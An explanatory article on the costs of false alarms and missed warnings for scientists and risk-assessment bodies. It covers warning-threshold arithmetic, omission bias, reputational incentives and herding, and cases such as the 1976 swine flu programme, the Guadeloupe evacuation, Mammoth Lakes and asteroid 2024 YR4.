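# False alarms and missed warnings: what each error costs scientists and the bodies that assess risk

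## What are false alarms and missed warnings, and how are their costs weighed?

A false alarm is a warning of a danger that turns out not to have existed. In a missed warning, the danger was real, but the people in a position to warn failed to announce it, understated it, or announced it too late. An assessor (anyone whose job is to judge how large a risk is) can make either error. So can an assessment body, an organised group of experts that reviews evidence for governments, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Weather forecasters and doctors face the same two errors, and much of the theory of how to balance them comes from fields like theirs, where warnings are frequent and their accuracy is recorded.

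The assessor either warns or stays silent, and the danger is either real or not. That gives four outcomes, shown here with their names in statistics:

| | Danger real | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Warn** | Correct warning (true positive) | False alarm (false positive) |
| **Stay silent** | Missed warning (false negative) | Correct silence (true negative) |

A correct warning can be hard to recognise afterwards. Suppose engineers warn that a dam is about to fail, and it holds only because the operator lowers the water in response. People living downstream may think the warning was a false alarm, even though the danger was real.

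No assessor can avoid both errors altogether, because the evidence is usually ambiguous. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure inside the eye. In their made-up figures, pressure readings range from 0 to 40 in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased eyes, so a reading of 25 could come from either. The doctor must set a cut-off somewhere in the overlap, and moving it to reduce one error increases the other.

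Their breast cancer example shows how reducing one error increases the other. A radiologist who orders further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. At a cut-off of 2%, the same radiologist catches 95 cancers and alarms 50 healthy women. If, say, one in twenty of the women examined has cancer, the lower cut-off alarms 38 more healthy women for each additional cancer found. Whether it is worth using depends on how bad a scare and a biopsy are compared with a tumour found late. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence.

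### A wrong finding, a wrong warning, a needless rule

Arguments about false alarms often go wrong because people use "false positive" for three different things: a mistaken scientific finding, a mistaken public warning and a needless regulation.

False alarms and missed warnings are defined most strictly for scientific findings. *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* (Adelman, 2004) describes the usual routine, in which a scientist starts from a "null hypothesis", typically that there is no effect, and checks whether the data are inconsistent with it. Rejecting a null hypothesis that is true is a Type I error, or false positive. Failing to reject one that is false is a Type II error, or false negative. Scientists can also disagree about how often a field produces false positives. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* (Blair,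 Saracci and colleagues, 2009) challenges the view that epidemiology is inherently prone to them because it is observational.

A result that is "significant at the 5% level" would turn up no more than 5% of the time if the chemical under study were harmless. It would be a mistake to conclude that the chemical is 95% likely to be harmful because, as Adelman points out, tests of this kind do not measure how likely a hypothesis is. A person deciding whether to issue a warning needs to know that likelihood.

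A mistaken finding can alarm the public without leading to regulation. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and his co-authors published a study of 12 children suggesting a link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. There was no link, and although the study caused great public alarm, no regulator acted on it. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, therefore class the case as an "unregulated alarm", along with the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer.

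They define "regulatory false positive" more narrowly. Authorities must have suspected a risk and imposed measures against it, and later evidence must show, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more on a scale borrowed from the IPCC), that the activity did not pose that risk. A decision to study the matter further does not count as a measure. Counting regulatory false positives will therefore turn up fewer errors than counting scares, though both counts can be accurate.

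### The warning threshold

How likely does a danger have to be before it is better to warn than to stay silent? Call the probability of danger p, the cost of a false alarm F and the cost of a missed warning L, and for now let the two correct outcomes cost nothing. An assessor who warns is wrong with probability 1 − p, so warning costs (1 − p) × F on average. Silence costs p × L on average. Warning is the cheaper course when

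p × L > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + L) > F, and so

p > F / (F + L)

The right-hand side is the warning threshold. When the two errors cost the same, the threshold is one half, so the assessor should warn only if the event is more likely than not. When a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

Of every 100 warnings issued at exactly that 1% probability, 99 will be false. Those false alarms cost 99F in total, which equals what the one real danger would have cost without a warning. At a probability of 2%, warning is well worthwhile, because every 100 warnings avert 198F of harm and cost 98F in false alarms.

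Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the same reasoning to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers running up the hill for an hour at $10 each lose $60. Three sheep at $200 each are worth $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, even though as many as 90% of his cries might then be false. (The villagers in the fable lost patience at about 67%.)

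Roulston and Smith divide the cost of responding by the loss, 60/600, where the formula above has F/(F + L). Both give 10%. Responding costs the villagers $60 whether or not there is a wolf, so a miss costs them only $540 more than a correct warning, and F/(F + L) is 60/(60 + 540). Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a paper on how computer classifiers should handle unequal errors, cautions that people easily make mistakes here by measuring different costs from different baselines. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, give a general version with a separate cost for each of the four outcomes. It reduces to F/(F + L) if F is the extra cost of a false alarm compared with correct silence, and L is the extra cost of a miss compared with a correct warning.

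The threshold sets a ceiling on the share of warnings that will be false, but the actual share can be lower. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains panic, pain and cough as defences that do little harm and that evolution has set to go off too often. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should run from any noise with at least a 1% chance of being a lion, and he concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms. That figure holds only for noises right at the threshold, and many noises will be more likely than that to be a lion. Roulston and Smith note that the overall share of false alarms depends on how often the higher probabilities come up. Suppose the boy's estimates are spread evenly between 10% and 100% on the days he cries wolf. The average is then 55%, so only 45% of his cries are false. For rare catastrophes,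 where high probabilities almost never come up, the share will be much nearer the ceiling.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from the probability at which people act how much worse they consider one error than the other. According to the National Academies' *Assessment of Diagnostic Technology*, many physicians would start blood-thinning treatment at as little as a 5 to 10% chance of a clot in the lung if the patient could not safely have the definitive test. They are in effect treating a missed clot as 9 to 19 times as bad as a needless course of treatment.

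The environmental economist Talbot Page applied this reasoning to toxic chemicals in 1978. He held that wrongly clearing a dangerous substance does much more harm than wrongly condemning a safe one. Still, as the National Academies summarise it, he advised balancing the costs of the two errors, which he thought clearly better than trying to avoid only one of them.

### A false warning can be a well-judged one

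The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of observers and modellers, issues a notice when an object more than about 10 metres across has a greater than 1% chance of hitting the Earth. It issued one on 29 January 2025 for 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres wide with a 1.3% chance of striking on 22 December 2032. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) also gave an almost 99% chance of a safe pass, and said that new observations might raise the chance of impact to a couple of tens of percent but would more likely bring it back under 1%.

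The estimated chance of impact reached 3.1% on 18 February. Five days later, more observations had lowered it to 0.004%, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear. The asteroid's path had stayed much the same, but astronomers now knew it more precisely. The notice was a false alarm, but it is hard to see what anyone did wrong, since 1.3% was a fair reading of the data in January.

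A costlier response needs a higher threshold. The minutes of IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) give a 10% chance of impact as the agreed threshold for planning on the ground. The chance for 2024 YR4 stayed well below that, so the asteroid justified a notice but not preparations for an evacuation.

Suppose an assessor issues ten independent warnings, each at a probability of 5%, and every one of those probabilities is sound. The chance that all ten prove false is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Even an assessor who judged the odds perfectly would more likely than not end up with ten false alarms.

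Ten false alarms in a row are weak evidence that an assessor is inventing dangers. Someone who invents dangers would produce that record every time, while a sound assessor whose warnings each have a 5% chance of coming true would produce it 60% of the time. The record is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely from the first as from the second. The sound assessor's chance of an unbroken run of false alarms falls below 5% only after 59 warnings, or about 300 if each warning has a 1% chance of coming true.

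Asteroid warnings don't yet have a record nearly that long. Before 2024 YR4, the most serious scare was Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres across whose estimated chance of hitting Earth reached almost 3% in late 2004, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026). If two asteroids each have a well-founded 3% chance of hitting Earth, there is a 94% chance that both will miss.

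But if the assessor had instead put each of the ten dangers at 50%, ten false alarms would happen only about one time in a thousand, and the critic would be right to stop listening. The record should be compared with the probabilities the assessor stated, which is impossible if the assessor stated none. The same comparison applies when an assessor gives no warning. With a threshold of 1%, an assessor who keeps quiet about dangers at 0.5% is following the rule correctly, and will miss a real one about once in 200 times.

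### Where the simple formula breaks down

The derivation assumes that a warning leads to action and that the action works. If the action averts only half the harm, a correct warning saves half as much, and the 1% threshold in the example above rises to about 2%. If nothing can be done, or if people have stopped listening, the warning may not be worth issuing at any probability.

The formula also assumes that the costs are known. Parag and colleagues, writing about epidemics, concede that decision-makers sometimes cannot know them. The threshold depends heavily on these costs. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. For a catastrophe with no obvious upper limit on its cost, the threshold approaches zero, so every conceivable danger qualifies for a warning and the formula is little help.

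The 60% figure also assumes that the warnings are independent. Ten warnings based on the same faulty model will fail together, so a critic learns little more from ten such false alarms than from one.

The formula covers only two choices, warning or not warning, but a real assessor can usually wait for better data. Waiting also allows harm to grow, and Parag and colleagues calculate by how much in a growing epidemic. If health services record only half of all infections, and record them one doubling time late, reported cases reach the level meant to trigger a response two doubling times after infections did. By then, there are four times as many infections as that level.

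Many dangers are also matters of degree. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* makes this point against Page's yes-or-no scheme. It argues that regulators mostly set exposure limits, and that a limit slightly too strict or too loose does little harm because society largely gets back on one side what it loses on the other. The chapter adds that this may not hold for biotechnology or climate change.

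The formula minimises the average cost, but people facing disaster may care more about the worst case. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, modelled a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that strikes one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses were lowest when the forecaster gave false alarms on 8% of the safe days. The best rate for limiting losses in an unusually bad month was 23%. But forecasts tend to become less skilful as events become more extreme, and Stephenson also found that for extremely rare events, warnings lower the average loss only if forecasters issue them much less often than the events occur.

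Throughout, F and L are costs to society as a whole. Each error has a different cost for the assessor who makes it, and using those costs instead can give a different threshold.

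## Why can a false alarm cost a scientist more than a missed warning?

Suppose an assessor loses 10 points of reputation whenever people blame them for an error of either kind. People blame the assessor for every false alarm, but for only one missed warning in ten. The assessor then loses an average of 1 point per missed warning, and putting these private losses into F/(F + L) gives a warning threshold of 10/(10 + 1), or about 91%.

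Where the threshold for society is 1%, as in the earlier example, an assessor who cares only about their own reputation will keep quiet about any danger they judge to be between 1% and 91% likely, even if they judge the evidence correctly. The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. If people also overlooked half of all false alarms, the private threshold would still be 5/(5 + 1), or 83%.

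The evidence on whether blame falls this unevenly ranges from controlled experiments to one climate scientist's account of losing his funding.

### A false alarm has an author

A warning usually has a known author and a predicted date. When nothing happens, critics know whom to blame, and the more precise the warning was, the sooner they can blame them. NASA warned in 1992 that an Arctic ozone hole might form that spring, so newspapers were attacking the warning by May.

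No scientist's name is attached to a missed warning. If a chemical turns out to cause cancer thirty years after it went on sale, hundreds of toxicologists could have spoken up, and some of them will have retired or died. Sharing the blame reduces each scientist's expected loss, just as making blame rare does. Even if blame for a miss is certain, ten people who share it equally lose 1 point each, so each must again be 91% sure of the danger before a warning is worth the risk.

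Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, say they know of no case comparable to NASA's in which environmentalists or the political left attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. Some scientists did criticise the IPCC for leaving faster ice loss out of its 2007 sea-level projections, but they were criticising a panel with many authors.

### Harm done by keeping quiet

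People tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. Spranca, Minsk and Baron tested for this bias in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (1991), using a story in which the omission is a missed warning. John, a club tennis player, is about to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. He knows that Lendl is allergic to the cayenne pepper in the club's salad dressing. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another Lendl orders it himself and John says nothing. Lendl gets a stomach ache in both endings.

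Of 57 students, 37 (65%) rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated silence as worse. The result was almost the same (68%) for a story about a witness who either lies to the police or tells them nothing. Among the students who rated the two choices differently, the average gap was about 28 points on a 100-point scale. Most of those who rated John's silence as less immoral said he had done less to cause the stomach ache.

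Perhaps the students thought that John meant more harm when he spoke up. In a second experiment, John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it. Of the 33 people who agreed that his intention was the same in both endings, 10 still judged the recommendation worse, and none judged the silence worse. So the bias remained, but in a much smaller share of people than in the first experiment.

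Ritov and Baron found a similar pattern in a 1990 experiment on vaccination, summarised in *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994). Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept up to 9 vaccine deaths per 10,000, yet most participants set a lower limit. These lower limits averaged about 5, as though a death from the vaccine were twice as bad as a death from flu. Some participants would accept no risk from the vaccine at all.

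The reluctance fell sharply when the researchers said that the children killed by the vaccine would have died of flu anyway. People seem to mind especially when their action harms someone who would otherwise have been unharmed. Baron and Ritov draw a parallel with the law, which held drug companies liable for harm caused by compulsory vaccines, even well-made ones, but not for harm caused by failing to produce a vaccine.

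Spranca and colleagues also asked 48 people to rate treating or not treating an infection, where one option carried a 20% risk of brain damage and the other 15%. Doing nothing scored 16 points higher on average than treating, on a scale from −100 to 100. The gap was 23 points when participants imagined themselves as public health officials and 11 when they imagined themselves as physicians, although the difference between the roles was not statistically significant. When inaction was the riskier option, participants rated it above treatment in only 13% of comparisons.

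Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute that the vaccine studies show a general bias. One criticism of the wider research is that people might distinguish acts from omissions only because they see the two side by side. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, tested this by repeating the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending of each story. Participants still judged the harmful action as more immoral, by a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. But they expected more regret after inaction than after action, the opposite of the classic finding. The evidence that other people judge silence less harshly is therefore stronger than the evidence that those who stay silent regret it less.

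*The Omission Strategy*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, proposes that people choose omissions because they expect a milder punishment for them.

None of these experiments compares a missed warning with a false alarm, since John's alternative to silence is to do harm deliberately. They also concern private individuals. Some students who saw no difference between lying and silence said the witness had a duty to report the truth. Assessors have that duty as part of their job, so people may forgive their silence less readily than a bystander's. An assessor who announces that there is no danger has also acted, so omission bias doesn't reduce the blame if the announcement proves wrong.

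### Critics on one side

A warning about a product or an industry can cost somebody a lot of money, which gives them good reason to attack it. *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge* (Freudenburg and Muselli, 2010) describes how such attacks can distort the science itself. Industry hires skilled experts to challenge unwelcome findings, while welcome findings get publicity and little scrutiny. Other scientists try to be fair to both sides, so they make allowances for the objections they keep hearing. Even if each of them acts in good faith, the accepted estimate drifts towards the findings that have been attacked less.

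Hansen and Tickner's main precedent is Paul Hirt's research on logging in American public forests. Hirt found that accepted estimates of how much timber could be cut sustainably rose to more than twice the level that later work supported. Hansen and Tickner add that some regulated companies have deliberately recruited reputable scientists, media experts and politicians to call on if a product is linked to a hazard.

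Some testimony suggests that attacks make scientists more cautious. Neil Harris, a contributing author to two IPCC reports, told Brysse and colleagues that industry had "absolutely vilified" Ben Santer, who led the 1995 chapter attributing global warming to human activity. Harris thought this had made scientists who wrote later assessments more careful about what they said. Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015), in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, argue that climate scientists responding to contrarians adopted the terms "pause" and "hiatus" for a halt in warming that the evidence did not support. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how many warnings scientists held back. Brysse and colleagues doubt that political attacks fully explain the caution they describe, because the attacks were concentrated in the United States and the caution was international.

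Public agencies can have their own reasons to prefer a reassuring answer. David Ozonoff and Leslie Boden of Boston University wrote that officials had often tried to minimise public concern whatever the situation, and that health departments had become "departments of public reassurance". *Inconclusive by Design* (Russell, Lewis and Keating, 1992), a report for two campaign groups, opens by quoting the passage. Agencies probably prefer reassurance because finding an effect would oblige them to act, perhaps at great expense and against the wishes of a local employer.

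An agency in that position wouldn't have to falsify anything to get a reassuring answer, because a small or crude study will often give one even if the people running it are honest. The epidemiologist Philippe Grandjean (2008) points out that a noisy study is more likely to miss a real link than to create a spurious one.

The same pressure would favor raising an alarm if the better-funded experts wanted one, as they might when the suspect product has a rich competitor.

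### Restraint and the fear of crying wolf

Scientists may also hold back because their colleagues expect it of them. Brysse and colleagues call this "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists are supposed to be dispassionate and moderate, and a frightening conclusion provokes emotion, so they demand more evidence for it than for a dull one. A scientist's career depends heavily on reputation among peers, and someone who sounds excited can lose standing before anyone has checked the data. (They also ask whether women pay a higher price than men for sounding dramatic, but leave that for future research.)

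They argue that scientists fear predicting too much harm more than predicting too little. A general fear of being wrong could not by itself explain why scientists lean toward predicting too little, because both errors are equally wrong.

They use the extinction of the dinosaurs to show that politics need not be involved. In the 1980s and 1990s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had caused it, even though no industry had anything at stake. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that a colleague faced with a catastrophic explanation would probably recommend the one that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". This resistance is a good example of scientists disliking drama, but the meteorite hypothesis was also new, and scientists ask for extra proof of most new ideas. Geologists also had their own reason to resist it, since their field had spent much of the nineteenth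 century getting away from biblical catastrophes.

In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, the climate scientist James Hansen (2007) writes that concern about "crying wolf" is more immediate than concern about "fiddling while Rome burns", and he links this to research on people's preference for rewards that come sooner. This preference could greatly raise the threshold for warning. Suppose an assessor loses 10 points now for a false alarm, but is certain to lose 10 points in 30 years for a miss. If the assessor discounts the future at 5% a year, the later loss counts as only 2.3 points, and the threshold is 10/(10 + 2.3), or 81%.

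Hansen's own evidence comes from a court case about car emissions, in which a lawyer challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He could not name one on the spot, though he had sensed deep concern in his conversations and emails with relevant scientists. A high threshold for speaking publicly would explain this difference, but so would scientists merely being less careful in emails than in public. Hansen concedes that he could not see how to prove his case.

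Scientists can have unselfish reasons to avoid false alarms. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that assessments follow a "crying wolf principle", because people stop believing someone who warns too often. If he is right, an assessor who protects their reputation also protects their ability to warn people in the future.

### Being wrong alone

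In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer suggested that global warming could cause the West Antarctic ice sheet to disintegrate and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen recalls that people treated the scientists who called this alarmist as more authoritative than Mercer, and that cautious scientists seemed to get research money more easily. After Hansen published a paper on the likely effects of fossil fuels in 1981, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised specific parts of the paper.

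These are one participant's recollections, and the funding decision could have had other reasons. But if he remembers correctly, he and Mercer suffered for disagreeing with their colleagues, not for raising a false alarm, because nobody yet knew who was right.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, model investment managers who want to seem able. Under certain circumstances, a manager will ignore substantive private information and copy other managers, which is rational for the manager but inefficient for society. Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding* that the key assumption is that able managers all see part of the same truth, while the others see unrelated noise. When what the able managers see is misleading, they all make the same mistake.

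The same reasoning can be applied to two assessors, each with an even chance of being competent. Suppose competent assessors all see the same evidence, which points the right way 80% of the time, and incompetent ones just guess. The first assessor gives a verdict, then the second. Outsiders take both verdicts at face value, and later find out whether the danger was real. Bayes' rule then gives the chance, in their eyes, that the second assessor is competent:

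| | First assessor right | First assessor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Second assessor right** | 65% | 53% |
| **Second assessor wrong** | 13% | 46% |

An assessor who is wrong when the other is right has only a 13% chance of being competent, because two competent assessors would never have disagreed. When both are wrong, an assessor still has a 46% chance of being competent, since the evidence may have misled them both.

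Suppose the first assessor has said there is no danger, but the second one's evidence points to danger. The two readings cancel out, leaving a 50% chance of danger. On the figures in the table, the second assessor gains by dissenting only if the danger is at least 88% likely. So the second assessor also says there is no danger, and the public hears two reassurances despite the even chance of danger.

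In a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that herding can occur in Scharfstein and Stein's model even when able managers' information is not correlated in this way. That makes the result more general, but it is still a theory about investors.

Herding can spread alarm as well as silence. If the first assessor had raised an alarm, the second would have had the same reason to raise one too. The model therefore predicts silence only where most colleagues are already silent, and more alarm once a scare is under way.

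### The disaster that doesn't happen

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so "00" could mean 1900 or 2000. During the 1990s programmers warned that this could disrupt banks, power supplies and other systems on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars, by common estimates, finding and fixing the faulty dates. Very little went wrong on the day, and many people concluded that the Year 2000 problem had been a false alarm.

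The fault was real. Engineers corrected it in many programs, and some of the programs they missed did fail. People still dispute how much of the money was well spent. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less and also had little trouble. Defenders reply that some of those countries depended less on computers, and that late starters could use software that suppliers had already repaired for other customers. The comparison is decent evidence that a cheaper effort would have prevented most of the harm, but much weaker evidence that doing nothing would have been safe, because every country did something.

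This kind of confusion can remove any incentive to warn. In the example at the start of this section, suppose people also mistake one in ten successful warnings for false alarms. If the danger is real, the assessor now loses 1 point on average whether they warn or not. If it isn't real, they lose 10 points by warning and nothing by staying silent. The assessor therefore does better to stay silent unless the danger is certain.

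Credit for averting a disaster could make up for this, but people may give credit less reliably than blame. In another experiment by Spranca and colleagues, a railway mechanic can switch a runaway train between a track where three men are working and a track where two are. Of 32 people, 21 thought it worse to switch the train towards the three men than to let it run towards them, and nobody thought the reverse. When the mechanic spared a man by switching the train towards the two, 10 people ranked this above leaving the train on course for two men, and 9 ranked it below.

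### What an alarm can earn

An assessor can also gain by warning, which the account so far leaves out. Critics of climate science often say that scientists exaggerate to win attention and funding. Brysse and colleagues reject this as a description of published climate research, but they also discuss the climatologist Stephen Schneider, who openly acknowledged the temptation. He wrote that winning public support required media coverage, and that scientists therefore had to offer "scary scenarios". His critics quote this as a confession, but in the full passage he was describing a conflict between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that scientists would manage to be both.

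Journals can also reward alarm. Freudenburg and Muselli note that journals prefer findings to non-findings, and that new evidence may get more attention if it departs from the accepted view in either direction. *The Lancet* published Wakefield's vaccine study of 12 children, and a leading journal would probably not have accepted a study that small if it had found nothing.

Newspapers seem to prefer alarming findings. Freudenburg and Muselli examined 137 articles about new climate findings in four leading American newspapers. Of these, 117 reported that things were worse than scientists had thought, and only five reported that they were better. Freudenburg and Muselli conclude that the scientific consensus had been too mild, but editors who prefer bad news would produce the same pattern, and the study can't easily separate the two explanations. They chose newspapers that earlier research had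 found too ready to present climate science as disputed, but a newspaper can quote sceptics in its political coverage and still prefer frightening science stories.

Suppose every warning, true or false, brings the assessor a reward of r points. The threshold in the opening example then falls from 10/11 to (10 − r)/11. A reward of 5 points lowers it to 45%, and a reward of 9 points lowers it to 9%. At 10 points, the assessor gains by warning about any risk, however unlikely.

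The reward and the penalty may go to different people. Hansen accepts that attention to global warming may have brought money into the field, but he is sure it did not help individuals like Mercer. The head of a research programme might therefore find it worthwhile to raise an alarm when a junior scientist would not. A warning also brings attention straight away, but one about the year 2100 cannot be proved wrong during its author's career, while one about next spring can. This gives scientists who want attention a reason to make their warnings vague or about the distant future.

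False alarms therefore do not always bring a heavier penalty than missed warnings. The penalty tends to be heavier for whichever error people can see and trace to somebody. If people in the opening example noticed every missed warning but blamed the assessor for only one false alarm in ten, the threshold would be 1/(1 + 10), or 9%. Drug regulators are closer to that position, because patients harmed by a medicine can find out who approved it, while patients who die waiting for one seldom know that it could have saved them.

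## What happened to scientists and agencies that raised false alarms?

David Sencer, who ran the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) during the swine flu scare of 1976, is probably the best-known official to lose a job over a false alarm. Four other famous disputes, over two volcanoes, the ozone layer and the flu pandemic of 2009, suggest that his case is not typical, though it is often presented that way.

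### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In early 1976 flu spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Most had that winter's ordinary strain, but about a dozen fell ill with a swine flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Blood tests showed that the virus had spread to more than 200 recruits, though *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* describes most of the infections as mild. Nobody found it spreading outside the base.

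Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, explain why the CDC didn't wait to see what the virus would do. Both men worked on the programme, so their account is partly a defence. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus. Manufacturers had also just finished making vaccine for the coming winter, and would normally have slaughtered the roosters that fertilised the eggs used to grow it. Without the roosters, they could not have made more vaccine for several months.

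On 13 March Sencer proposed buying enough vaccine for the whole population. He argued in a memo to the health secretary that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". One member of the CDC's advisory committee wanted to make the vaccine but store it. Health officials feared that if they stored the vaccine, the flu would spread faster than they could vaccinate people, and President Ford announced the full programme.

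Vaccination began in October and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks, but the epidemic never came. Doctors found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is usually temporary but can kill. Later estimates put the excess at roughly one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December. Four days later *The New York Times* ran an opinion article entitled "Swine Flu Fiasco", and on 7 February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer. Jimmy Carter had become president 18 days earlier, and the change of government may have made the dismissal easier.

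Hansen and Tickner count the programme among their four regulatory false positives, but it may have been a reasonable bet. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for Califano in 1978, reported that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* gives the American death toll of the 1918 pandemic as 546,000. At a 2% chance of a repeat of 1918, vaccination that prevented a tenth of the deaths would have saved 1,092 lives on average. The programme's budget was $137 million, or about $125,000 per life saved.

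That figure looks reasonable, although it would be much higher for a milder pandemic, like those of 1957 and 1968. The calculation also supports making the vaccine more strongly than it supports giving it to 45 million people when there was no sign of the virus. Storing the vaccine would have avoided the paralysis cases but risked starting vaccination late. Sencer and Millar themselves call the decision to begin vaccinating "worthy of serious question and debate".

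Thirty years later, they still concluded that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. American officials seem to have agreed. When another new swine flu virus appeared in 2009, they again ordered vaccine for the whole country, and roughly 80 million Americans received it.

### The evacuation of Basse-Terre

La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, exploded on 8 July 1976 after a year of increasing earthquakes beneath it, throwing out steam and old rock. Scientists had to work out whether fresh magma was rising underneath, because that could lead to a much more violent eruption, like the one that killed about 28,000 people on nearby Martinique in 1902.

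*The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)* (Beauducel and Besson, 2008) reports that about 25,000 people left on their own initiative after the first explosion. In mid-July Haroun Tazieff, the best-known volcanologist in France, announced that the population was in no danger at all, and then left the island. A month later the scientists Robert Brousse and John Tomblin advised the authorities to evacuate, and about 73,000 people had to leave their homes.

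One reason for the 1976 volcanic alarm in Guadeloupe was a mistaken report that the ash contained fresh glass, which would have meant that new magma was close to the surface. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015) report in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* that the evacuation lasted four to six months and cost the equivalent of about 60% of Guadeloupe's annual GDP. No major eruption followed, and nobody died.

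During the autumn Tazieff quarrelled publicly with the geochemist Claude Allègre over whether magma was involved. An international committee met in November and could not settle the question, but recommended letting people return. The official return began on 1 December. The volcano then exploded ten more times, and the explosion of 29 January 1977 was among the largest of the crisis.

*Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) later estimated how likely an eruption had been, given the evidence. The researchers asked experts how strongly each kind of observation points to rising magma, and combined the answers in a model. The model gives a 40% chance of a magmatic eruption and a 50% chance of no eruption for 31 August 1976. Evacuating took three days, so waiting for certainty could have been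 fatal, and a 40% chance seems ample reason to evacuate. However, the experts knew how the crisis had ended, and not every magmatic eruption would have destroyed the towns.

Beauducel and Besson compare the timing of the Basse-Terre evacuation with events at four volcanoes, including Mount St Helens and Pinatubo, where magma arrived between 53 and 186 days after the first steam explosion. The evacuation was complete 38 days after the first explosion, and people started going home 146 days after it. By that standard the authorities didn't evacuate too soon, and may have let people back too early. But the comparison includes only volcanoes where magma followed, so it can't show how often no magma arrives after a steam explosion.

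Islanders blamed the scientists generally, but the one who lost his post was Tazieff, who had said there was no danger. Allègre, the new director of the Paris institute where both men worked, removed him as head of its volcanology service that autumn. Tazieff had claimed far more certainty than the evidence allowed, but he was right about the outcome. His removal is better evidence that scientists suffer for quarrelling with colleagues than that they suffer for raising false alarms.

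### A notice at Mammoth Lakes

Mammoth Lakes is a Californian ski resort on the edge of Long Valley, a huge volcanic crater. Four strong earthquakes struck the area in May 1980, and geologists then found that the middle of the crater had risen about 25 centimetres. After more earthquake swarms, the US Geological Survey (USGS) issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard in late May 1982, the lowest of its three warning levels.

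In 1982, residents of Mammoth Lakes learned from a newspaper that the United States Geological Survey was warning of a possible eruption, because communication between the federal and state governments had delayed the official announcement. They were furious, and no eruption followed. *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn’t erupt in 1982* (2022), an opinion piece by Todd Balf in the Los Angeles Times, reports that scientists found threatening messages in their cars and that local people renamed the agency the United States Guessing Survey. An estate agent warned David Hill, who led the monitoring, that somebody might put a bomb in his car.

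Balf writes that tourism collapsed and that estate agents claimed a fall in sales of up to 50%. *Earthquake and volcano hazard notices* (1990), an economic study, found no effect on the number of visitors, although investment suffered and owners thought their homes had lost value. Sales could also have fallen because mortgage rates were above 15% for much of 1982, or because the earthquakes themselves put buyers off.

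It is debatable whether the notice was a false alarm, because it announced a potential hazard and the hazard was real. *A Color Code for Communicating Volcanic Hazard Information* (Hill, 2002) links the unrest since 1980 to magma that rose to within three or four kilometres of the surface. Volcanic carbon dioxide killed four people in the area in 1998 and 2006. But many residents had taken the notice for a forecast of an eruption, so they judged it by whether an eruption followed.

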